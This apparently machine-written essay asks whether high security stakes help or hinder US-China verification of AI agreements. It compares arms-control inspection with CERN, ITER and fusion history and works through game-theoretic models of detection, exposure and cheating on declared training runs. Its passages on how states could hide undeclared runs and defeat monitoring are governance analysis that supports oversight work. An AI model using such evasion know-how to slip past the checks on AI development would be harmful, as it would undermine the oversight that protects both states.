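# Do high security stakes make joint AI verification harder or easier to achieve than big science?

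## The two views and the kinds of cooperation they compare

Joint verification of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which rival states check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Most writing about it concerns the United States and China. Some writers hold that AI bears too directly on national security for rivals to cooperate on it as they did on a fusion reactor and a space station. Others answer that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces because those forces were so dangerous, and that the danger from AI could have the same effect. They disagree partly because "stakes" can mean the temptation to cheat, the gain from a deal, or the secrets that checking exposes.

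The answer affects how joint AI verification should be designed. Planners who copy a physics laboratory will pool money, bring scientists from every side into one building and publish what they find, while those who copy an arms treaty will specify exactly what each inspector may see and assume that the other side would cheat if it could. If neither precedent fits, the work may belong with more ordinary bodies, such as technical standards organizations.

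### What joint AI verification would involve

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation, and to let the other side monitor it. (A training run is the process, often months long, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well.) A state breaks the agreement if it fails to declare any run above the threshold. Domestic regulation has already used similar thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) as the level that had come to trigger extra scrutiny.

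Each state then has two jobs. It must confirm that the declared runs are what the other side says they are, and it must make sure that the other side has no large run under way at an undisclosed site. Doing the first job perfectly achieves little if the second fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part.

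In Daley's version, national law would oblige laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would ask for "managed access", a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. The bargain gives each side warning without requiring either to slow down. Daley assumes both want that warning, and says verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

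The same rule could rest on quite different machinery, and three forms of it need separate names.

Under *agreed monitoring*, each state sends its own inspectors or installs its own instruments, and the agreement specifies where they may go and what they may record. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a low-tech version modelled on the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, check them for tampering, audit security and set up cameras.

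A *jointly run inspectorate*, such as Daley's secretariat, moves the work into one organisation that answers to both governments. A treaty can also combine the two forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a shared technical body and also lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

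For a *jointly built AI verifier*, engineers from both rival states would design and build hardware and software, perhaps including an AI model, that examines secret records and releases only an agreed answer. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes something close to this, a secure, neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The inspected state first runs its computations on its own machines, which also produce a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it. The state later brings the data to the centre, where the fingerprint shows whether it is the original data. A checking program then runs on the data, and the other side sees only the result. How well such a system could keep its secrets from a great power's intelligence services is an open engineering question.

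Most verification mechanisms in past agreements took the first form. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 mechanisms from 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015, by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, 53 per cent of mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, 26 per cent relied on a body that the treaty created, and 21 per cent used an existing outside organisation. Uppsala University (2026) uses the same three categories and explores a three-layer hybrid regime for a future AI treaty, but does not consider whether the United States and China would sign one. None of the three categories covers an instrument that the parties build together. Such a project would have the purpose of an arms treaty, but its daily work would be more like that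 of a shared laboratory, so both precedents are relevant.

### Three big-science projects

Big science here means large research facilities that several states fund and run together. Three come up often in the debate on AI.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European nations founded it in 1954 to pool expertise and money for fundamental research on a scale that, as Chatham House notes, no single country could afford. They mainly share the accelerators, the machines that bring particles to high energies, and the results. CERN also cooperated beyond the West. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) records cooperation agreements with the Soviet Union from 1967 and observer status for Russia from 1991 to 2022.

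ITER is an experimental reactor being built in southern France to develop nuclear fusion as a source of energy. According to ITER's *History*, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the idea to US President Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and each has its own agency to procure parts of the machine. It is the only one of the three projects in which the United States and China are both full members.

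The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit that has been continuously crewed since 2000. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states built it, each contributing modules or equipment. They share crew time, power and transport. China is not a partner and operates its own station.

### Nuclear verification

For most of the Cold War, the superpowers watched each other's nuclear forces from outside, with satellites, radar, seismometers and spies. This is unilateral monitoring, since it needs no help from the state being watched. In the arms agreements of 1972, the two sides called the lawful part of this monitoring "national technical means", and each promised not to interfere with the other's.

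On-site inspection came later and with difficulty. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Inspections would have provided assurance, since seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. The two countries did not regularly open missile sites to each other's inspectors until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and the START treaty of 1991 extended the practice to long-range weapons.

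Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civil programmes to make them. An "IAEA for AI" is therefore a different model from US-Soviet style mutual inspection, although writers on AI often draw on both as examples of nuclear arms control.

### The view that AI is too sensitive to share

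The first view runs as follows.

1. Rivals could share CERN, ITER and the space station because the work there had little direct military use.
2. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, has a great deal of military use, and the methods for building it are valuable secrets.
3. Working on it together would put those secrets within the partner's reach.
4. Rivals will therefore find joint AI verification harder to achieve than big science.

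Belfield comes closest to this. Belfield writes that CERN, ITER and the space station are primarily scientific projects, whereas frontier AI is "arguably a vital strategic asset" and the risks of espionage and model theft are very high. Belfield calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", and would rather see the United States build frontier AI with its allies, on the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share costs and receive technology according to their contribution.

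But Belfield is writing about a joint project to *build* advanced AI, and does not take the fourth step, from building to checking. The same paper also proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, which would spread access to AI and its benefits while monitoring whether states keep to agreed safeguards. The agency would have leverage because states outside the regime could not import the most advanced chips.

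Other writers want to copy big science despite the security problem, usually under the slogan "CERN for AI", which covers several different projects. Hoos and Irgens's *The European Commission is playing with words* presents it as a way for Europe to gain control over a key technology, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a plan for such an institution with a similar aim. Neither proposal has much to do with cooperation between rivals. Sastry and colleagues mention other possibilities, including a facility that only supplies computing power to researchers and one that works only on making AI safe.

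In a more ambitious version, the most relevant here, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian effort. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety and agree on a plan for scaling up. Only then would they develop AI well beyond human level, and finally distribute weaker versions of it around the world. Brundage acknowledges that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent, that military uses are "one of the hardest parts", and that more work on verification is needed to know what is possible. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan that combines the two models. A "CERN for AI" would carry out frontier training in one facility and share the resulting models, and an IAEA-style agency would supervise it.

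### The view that danger makes checking possible

The opposing argument starts from the price that states are willing to pay.

1. Intrusive checking is costly, and states accept it only when a secret breach by the other side could do them grave harm.
2. Nuclear weapons put Washington and Moscow in that position, and although neither trusted the other, they ended up admitting each other's inspectors.
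3. Advanced AI could put rivals in the same position.
4. High stakes therefore make joint verification easier to achieve, because they give both sides a reason to bear its costs.

Baker (2023) makes a cautious version of this argument in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker expects nuclear and AI verification to be similar in several respects: inspectors would have to deal with companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and verify nationwide inventories of items that have both civil and military uses. But states were likely to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, since AI security was a fairly low priority at the time. Baker added that this difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing. This claim is much weaker than the fourth step above, since greater willingness to accept costly verification does not guarantee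 an agreement.

The simplest institution to propose is an inspectorate, usually modeled on the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works often discuss the IAEA, but most of the analyses also stress its limits. Their reasons are that the agency has had trouble with enforcement, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that there is no shared alarm about AI like the alarm that followed Hiroshima.

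In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) also reason from danger, but they propose a joint laboratory. They argue that a race could tempt the side that was falling behind to attack before it was too late, so both countries would do better to obtain powerful AI at the same time. They reject disarmament because, while a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, a state that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicine, science and wealth it would have produced. Models would be easy to share, since anyone can copy software, but neither side could be sure that the other was not keeping a better one back. Instead of relying on a promise that would be hard to check, they propose merging a leading American and a leading Chinese laboratory and funding the result well enough to keep it ahead of everyone else. The joint laboratory would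 train one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and the two governments would split the computing power for running it roughly equally.

In support, they cite the 1985 Geneva summit, where Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. That summit also set ITER in motion.

Two further works fall between the camps because they favor having rivals do research together without sharing the whole enterprise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an international agency or a shared monopoly over advanced AI would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. They think collaborative research on AI safety might succeed even if those schemes fail. *In Which Areas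 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) names verification mechanisms as one of the areas best suited to such research, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for checking nuclear limits.

### Those who reject the nuclear comparison

A third group disputes the second view's premise that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the history to be a guide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology whose uses are mostly commercial, while the most consequential use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Second, AI has no ingredient that a few states can withhold from the rest, as they can enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they are smuggled, competitors will learn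 to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. The commentary accepts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might change the third point, but calls the idea unproven.

The commentary does not endorse the first view, which objected that AI is too closely tied to security. Its own objection is that AI is too widely useful, and too easily copied, for nuclear-style controls. It prefers models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which help states coordinate the use of technologies that many of them already have.

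Defenders of the comparison tend to claim less for it than its critics suppose. Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies will not carry over. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, accepts that the parallels have limits and recommends borrowing particular ideas, such as reciprocal steps to reduce risk. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic" because arms control offers tools for thinking about access, espionage and tolerable uncertainty. But Daley cautions that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other, which might be missing in a race for a lasting AI monopoly.

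## What "security stakes" means

"Security stakes" can mean three things. The *temptation to cheat* is what a state expects to gain by secretly breaking an agreement, after accounting for the chance of being caught. The *gain from a deal* is the combined benefit to both sides of avoiding an arms race or a war. *Exposure* is the useful information that checking reveals beyond whether a state has kept the rules.

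AI could increase all of them. A state that secretly trained a far stronger model might gain a military advantage over a rival that had kept its word. Both states would benefit from avoiding a race that left no time for safety work. An inspector counting chips might also learn which parts of a data centre do military work. The temptation to cheat and the exposure of secrets make a deal harder to reach, while the larger shared gain makes it easier, so high stakes alone do not determine how hard a deal is to reach.

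### Why states cooperate more on trade than on arms

In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Charles Lipson (1984) asked why lasting cooperation is more common in economic affairs than in security affairs. No world government enforces promises in either field, so the lack of one cannot explain the difference. Lipson started from the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Players who meet only once both cheat, but cooperation can survive if they expect to keep meeting, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round.

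Trade fits this picture well. A country whose partner quietly raises a tariff loses some sales, finds out, and raises a tariff of its own. In security affairs, Lipson argued, a state that cooperates while the other cheats can suffer a grave loss at once, and poor monitoring may keep it from noticing in time. If the loss is bad enough, the state will be unable to retaliate. Drawing on fellow political scientist Robert Jervis, Lipson wrote that conditions are best for cooperation when being cheated does a state little harm but a breakdown of cooperation does it great harm in the long run. He thought such cases were more common in economics. He also observed that as each side's fear of a pre-emptive strike grew, cooperation on strategic weapons became harder "precisely when it is most needed".

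This only partly supports the view that AI is too sensitive for rivals to cooperate on. Jervis's best case depends on how much a state loses if it is cheated and how much it loses in a breakdown, and a dangerous technology can raise both losses. Lipson's answer also doesn't explain why states that want a deal so rarely let inspectors in to monitor them.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because inspectors learn too much. Their model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which may arm. The two dispute a set of issues, modeled as a prize worth 1 in every round that they can divide between them. The rounds continue indefinitely, and a payoff in the next round is worth only δ (delta) times as much as the same payoff now. Each round goes as follows.

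1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the prize for that round. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in costly conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Everyone learns of a success immediately, and from then on A must offer B a larger share to avoid conflict.
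4. If the attempt fails, A still has a chance τ (tau) of finding out that B tried. This chance is higher if B has opened itself to monitoring.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed to inspection, and A either tolerates this, uses force, or arms in turn. Coe and Vaynman explain in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its intentions, since everyone already expects it to arm. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of a hidden programme, though American officials took Iraq's refusals as such evidence before 2003.

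In a deal, B does not arm and A rewards it with a larger share of the prize. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would have without a deal.

### When unilateral monitoring is enough

Suppose first that A relies on satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

G is B's gain from arming, which is what B would have once armed minus what it would have if A caught and punished it. S is the surplus, the model's version of the gain from a deal. It equals the total value of the prize over all rounds minus what the two states would get without a deal.

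The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B has a chance λ of gaining G in the next round and gives up k to try. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer B for complying, because A would be better off without a deal if it gave more. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because success is public and ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The expression in square brackets is the probability that B loses the reward.

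Solving for τ gives the smallest chance of detection that will keep B honest:

τ ≥ [(λG − k/δ)/S − λ] / (1 − λ)

Coe and Vaynman call the need to reach this level the transparency requirement. It depends only on the ratios between S, G and k, which matters a good deal for the argument about stakes.

As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and G = 3. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05 = 0.22, while the left-hand side of the original condition is 0.09 + 0.81τ. A deal is possible if A has at least a 16 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each round.

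| Case | Gain from arming (G) | Gain from a deal (S) | Cost of trying (k) | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Gain from arming doubles | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gain from a deal doubles | 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All three double | 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

If only the gain from arming doubles, a deal requires three times the chance of detection. If only the gain from a deal doubles, almost any monitoring is good enough. Doubling all the gains and losses has no effect, because it only changes the units they are measured in. So anyone who argues that high stakes make a deal harder or easier has to show which quantity grows faster.

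In the full model, S and G cannot vary as freely, because both depend on how B fares when A punishes it. If punishment is one unit harsher, S rises from 1 to 2, G rises from 3 to 4, and the required chance of detection falls from 0.16 to 0.08. A technology that makes conflict worse for B can therefore increase the gain from arming and still make a deal easier.

None of these deals needs detection to be certain. US Secretary of State George Shultz made the same point about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, when he testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

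### Temptation and gain in the case of AI

The terms of an agreement affect the temptation to cheat as much as the technology does. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state with advanced nuclear skills needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred weapons than under a limit of zero, because cheating on a limit of zero shifts the balance of power more. By the same reasoning, a state would gain less from hiding a training run if its rival were free to train than if the rival had stopped. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly compares AI agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. It adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, since states then have more to lose by abandoning it.

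According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an agreement would spare the two sides the expense of an unconstrained arms race and the danger of preventive war by the side that is falling behind. It would also give them the trade that common rules make possible, and protection against accidents and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the gain from superintelligence is so large that it removes the temptation to race for it. The paper starts from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. On those assumptions, it argues, a race could provoke a war. The race could also end with the winner losing control of the system, or with a few people using it to take over the winner's own government. A state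 would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected its rival to do so. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0, restraint is the better choice for any state that thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to comply, so quite weak verification would be enough. (Their table gives the lone racer 0 and its rival 2, which would leave no dilemma.) They add that states with so much to gain would probably accept a relatively high risk of revealing some sensitive information.

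Whether high stakes help or hurt agreement depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is to the state that wins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower, and assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally if both pause. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and racing lowers it by 0.8. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause and 20 per cent if only one does. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says these values are illustrations, but they show that the disagreement is about the payoff to the lone racer. If its risk of catastrophe were above 34 per cent, racing alone would be worth less than 2.5, and a country would no longer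 gain by breaking a mutual pause.

### What cooperative monitoring adds

When satellites and spies cannot detect cheating reliably enough, B has to let A look more closely. The transparency requirement still applies, now with the higher chance of detection that inspectors provide. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a conflict, and that adds a second condition:

1 + δF − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

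F is what A would get from a conflict after its inspectors had been inside B's facilities. N is what B would have once armed, and V is what B would have without a deal. The left-hand side adds the least A would accept, given that it could attack using what it had learned, to the least B would accept, given that it could expel the inspectors and start arming openly. The 1 is there because B can do this only after accepting the current round's offer. The right-hand side is the value of the whole prize over all rounds. If the two minimums add up to more than the prize, no division of it will keep both states in the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the inequality the security requirement.

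The same invented numbers show how much exposure a deal can survive. With δ = 0.9, the whole prize is worth 10. Suppose that without a deal A would get 8.5 and B 0.5, leaving a surplus of 1. Suppose also that B would have 3.5 once armed, a gain of 3. The condition then holds if F is at most about 9.26. F would be 8.5 if the inspectors learned nothing useful, so the deal can survive exposure worth up to about 0.76 to A.

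Smaller amounts of exposure also make a deal harder to sustain. Suppose inspections raise A's payoff from a conflict to 9 and lower B's to 0.3. The security requirement still holds, but the deal now has to leave A with at least 9. The surplus therefore falls to 0.7, and A has less to offer B for complying. The chance of detection needed to keep B in compliance almost doubles, from 0.16 to 0.31, and reaching it may require more intrusive inspections.

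A deal with inspectors is possible only if some level of openness meets the transparency requirement without breaking the security requirement. Whether such a level exists depends largely on where a state keeps its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two bans meant to prevent nuclear bombs, one on producing the material for them and one on turning that material into weapons. A few large plants produce the material, and they are hard to disguise. A state can turn it into weapons quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more to be equally confident that the state was obeying the second ban.

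In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and occur in the same places. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from ordinary civilian work.

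So far the model has one state arming and the other watching, but an agreement between the United States and China would bind both. Coe and Vaynman cover that case in their appendix. The surplus from a deal must now outweigh both states' temptations combined. If each state faces the temptation of 0.22 from the worked example and S is still 1, each needs a 43 per cent chance of catching the other. If S rises to 2 because the deal now saves both from arming, the figure returns to 16 per cent. The limit on exposure is stricter, since no deal is possible if inspections reveal too much about either state.

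### A large temptation need not prevent a deal

The most surprising result of Coe and Vaynman's model is that a deal is always possible when inspections expose nothing, however great the temptation to cheat.

Their reasoning starts from what would happen without a deal. Suppose that B could quickly build a decisive weapon and that A could respond only slowly. A is then in a bad position whether or not it signs. If inspectors would see B's cheating as soon as it began, signing leaves A no worse off, because B would arm and A would respond just as slowly as they would without a deal. If B does not cheat, both states save the cost of arming and responding. In the worked example, B can gain at most 10 from arming, because the whole prize is worth 10. Even if B stood to gain the full 10, with S still equal to 1, a 94 per cent chance of detection would deter it.

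This result seriously challenges the claim that AI is too important for rivals to verify. If it held for AI, the obstacle to verification would be the secrets inspectors learned, not the importance of the technology. But the result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit AI poorly.

### Can a state still respond after it detects cheating?

Coe and Vaynman assume that each round is short, so that B makes little progress before A can act. A's response may take a long time to work, but A must be able to begin it early. In the worked example, if the chance of success in one round, λ, rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other values stay the same, the detection chance needed rises from 0.16 to 0.78. Once λ passes about 0.35, even certain detection is not enough, because B is too likely to finish before A reacts.

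A training run that lasts months gives the other side time to respond if monitors detect it while it is under way. Daley points out that if a regime detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants evidence from chips during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Gan estimates how the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause. In Gan's scenario, the follower starts six months behind. If it cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But installed computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two. At first, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the available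 time is enough to deter cheating. As that time shrinks, maintaining the same chance requires more intensive and expensive monitoring. After month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Gan includes the expense of monitoring but not exposure; including exposure would make that date earlier.

Two equally advanced countries have even less time, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can begin only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage.

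Detection also deters cheating only if the other side is willing to respond. In Gan's model, the response is to restart development and return to the race. In a scenario where that race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, and the follower knows this, so it doesn't fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, the race is less dangerous and the threat to restart becomes credible, which makes an agreement possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts almost no time at the same monitoring cost. The dates depend on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is more general. It complicates the view that danger makes checking possible, because more danger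 gives states a stronger reason to agree but can also make them unwilling to enforce the agreement.

### Would a successful cheater reveal itself?

In the model, everyone learns immediately when B succeeds in arming. Coe and Vaynman justify this by arguing that B would want to show off its new weapon to get a better bargain. But a state with a secret AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for example to speed up its own research. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect advances towards human-level AI to be fairly visible, because companies lead the work and have commercial reasons to publicise it. They also warn that this commercial industry could provide cover for military projects. The assumption is therefore reasonable for commercial products but weaker for secret government programmes.

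### False alarms

In the model, A may miss cheating, but it never sees cheating where there is none. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. As a rough guide to what counts as high, a deal that ended at the first alarm would last a little over eight years on average if the chance of a false alarm were 1 per cent each month, and ten months if it were 10 per cent.

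AI seems likely to produce many ambiguous signals because, as Daley notes, the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Negotiators can reduce the danger by requiring that an alarm lead to an inspection before any penalty, but each extra inspection increases exposure.

### Do governments know what is at stake?

Both states in the model know every value except whether B has secretly invested. If two governments disagreed about the gain from arming, they might fail to agree on inspections even if both were sincere. In the worked example, a government that believed the gain was 3 would consider a 16 per cent chance of detection sufficient, while a rival that believed it was 6 would insist on 49 per cent, and therefore on much more access.

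Nobody has measured the military value of advanced AI, because it does not exist yet. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about advanced AI, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence. Such leaders would see little to gain by cheating on a deal, but they would also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, and therefore the benefit of a deal. Leaders who take superintelligence seriously may not want a deal either. Daley observes that a state that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has no reason to accept monitoring, even if the state behind it would welcome the warning that monitoring provides.

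Uncertainty can also reduce the temptation. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gaps between the leading powers to be short and hard to measure, and think this makes a state less inclined to risk everything on a temporary lead. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build it if it does not, so it chooses to build. Verification that lowered the government's estimate for its rival to below 10 per cent would reverse that choice.

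### States are not single actors

A and B each act as one decision-maker, but in AI, private companies own much of what inspectors would want to see. Daley lists laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies among the organizations that would have to carry out an agreement, and notes that each has its own secrets and incentives. A company might hide a training run from its own government, which would then face penalties for cheating it had not ordered. But Vaynman and Volpe argue that firms would also have commercial reasons to accept common rules, such as higher prices from government customers and access to markets that would otherwise exclude them.

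Domestic politics also affects how much detection is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a complete test ban used a real technical uncertainty. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater, then argued that any remaining risk ruled out a treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about undeclared training runs.

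Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents succeed mainly because inspections usually expose a lot. If inspections revealed little, governments could accept enough of them to satisfy the sceptics. This is plausible if a sceptic wants a particular level of assurance, but less convincing if, as Daley fears, opponents raise the standard each time inspectors meet it.

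## Whether big science worked because little was at stake

The view that AI is too sensitive for rivals to share assumes that states could build CERN, ITER and the space station together because the work had little to do with national security. That assumption would be wrong if governments had joined for security reasons, or if the work had brought foreign partners close to military secrets. These possibilities should be considered separately because a strong security motive need not prevent a deal, but enough exposure (the useful secrets that checking reveals) can.

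### CERN

CERN best fits the idea that big science worked because little was at stake. Under its convention, signed in 1953, the laboratory has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Most of what a visiting physicist from a rival state could learn there would therefore soon appear in a journal anyway.

Security did play some part in CERN's founding. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a European laboratory at a UNESCO conference in 1950, when the US government wanted its allies to rebuild their science. West Germany was one of the twelve founders, although the Allies still restricted its nuclear research when the talks began. It could join more easily because the laboratory would do no secret work. But these motives concerned relations among Western countries.

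The rival bloc took part later and in a smaller role. CERN's *Russian Federation*, a chronology of these ties, dates the first contacts with individual Soviet scientists to 1964, three years before the first formal agreement. Russia never became a member state, but in 1996 it signed a protocol promising parts for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), some of the Russian material came from a Soviet Navy stockpile of brass shell casings, more than a million of which workers melted down to make parts for one of the detectors.

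CERN is good evidence that rivals can work together when doing so exposes them to almost no security risk. It is weaker evidence that high stakes make cooperation harder, because particle physics mattered little to the security of either Moscow or Washington.

### Fusion research comes out of secrecy

Fusion, the process in which light atomic nuclei merge and release energy, began as a military subject, and governments kept the research secret. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009), a set of slides by a physicist from the Soviet programme, attributes this military interest to demand for plutonium. Around 1950 the nuclear powers wanted more plutonium for bombs. They made it with spare neutrons from fission reactors, which release about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) for each spare neutron. Fusing two forms of hydrogen releases about 17.5 MeV and a single fast neutron, which engineers could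 in principle multiply so that one neutron was available for making plutonium. If a plant's cost rises with its power, fusion would supply plutonium at roughly a tenth of the price.

In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of Soviet fusion research, gave the first open presentation of fusion results at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. According to Chuyanov, Kurchatov was able to persuade Khrushchev to allow it partly because the Soviet Union had solved its plutonium problem in other ways, so the military was no longer interested in the research. Fusion had also proved much harder than expected and seemed to need a worldwide effort, while success would give humanity an enormous source of energy. The British government then opened its own programme. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1958, Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, welcomed the fact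 that scientists "can now all talk and work together freely".

This episode gives the first view its best support in the history of big science, because the scientists could speak openly only after the military use had faded. However, Chuyanov was giving a personal account half a century later, and the difficulty of the problem might have been reason enough to seek help. The episode also suggests that a subject can lose its sensitivity quickly, since a rival had much less to gain from learning the same physics in 1956 than in 1950.

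### A British team checks a Soviet claim

In 1968, twelve years after Harwell, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich told a conference in Novosibirsk that a machine in Moscow called T-3 had heated electrons to more than 10 million degrees and confined the hot gas, or plasma, for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma in place with magnetic fields. Chuyanov recalls that the plasma in Princeton's rival design had never passed 1 million degrees or lasted longer than a thousandth of a second. Many Western physicists found the Soviet results hard to believe.

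ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* recounts that the Soviet side asked for the check. Artsimovich suggested to Bas Pease, director of the Culham fusion laboratory in England, that a British team come and measure the temperature itself. Both sides stood to gain, because the Soviet physicists wanted confirmation of their figures and the British wanted a demanding test for a technique they had spent five years developing. The British team fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light scattered by its electrons. Fast-moving electrons shift the wavelength of that light, so the spread of wavelengths reveals the temperature.

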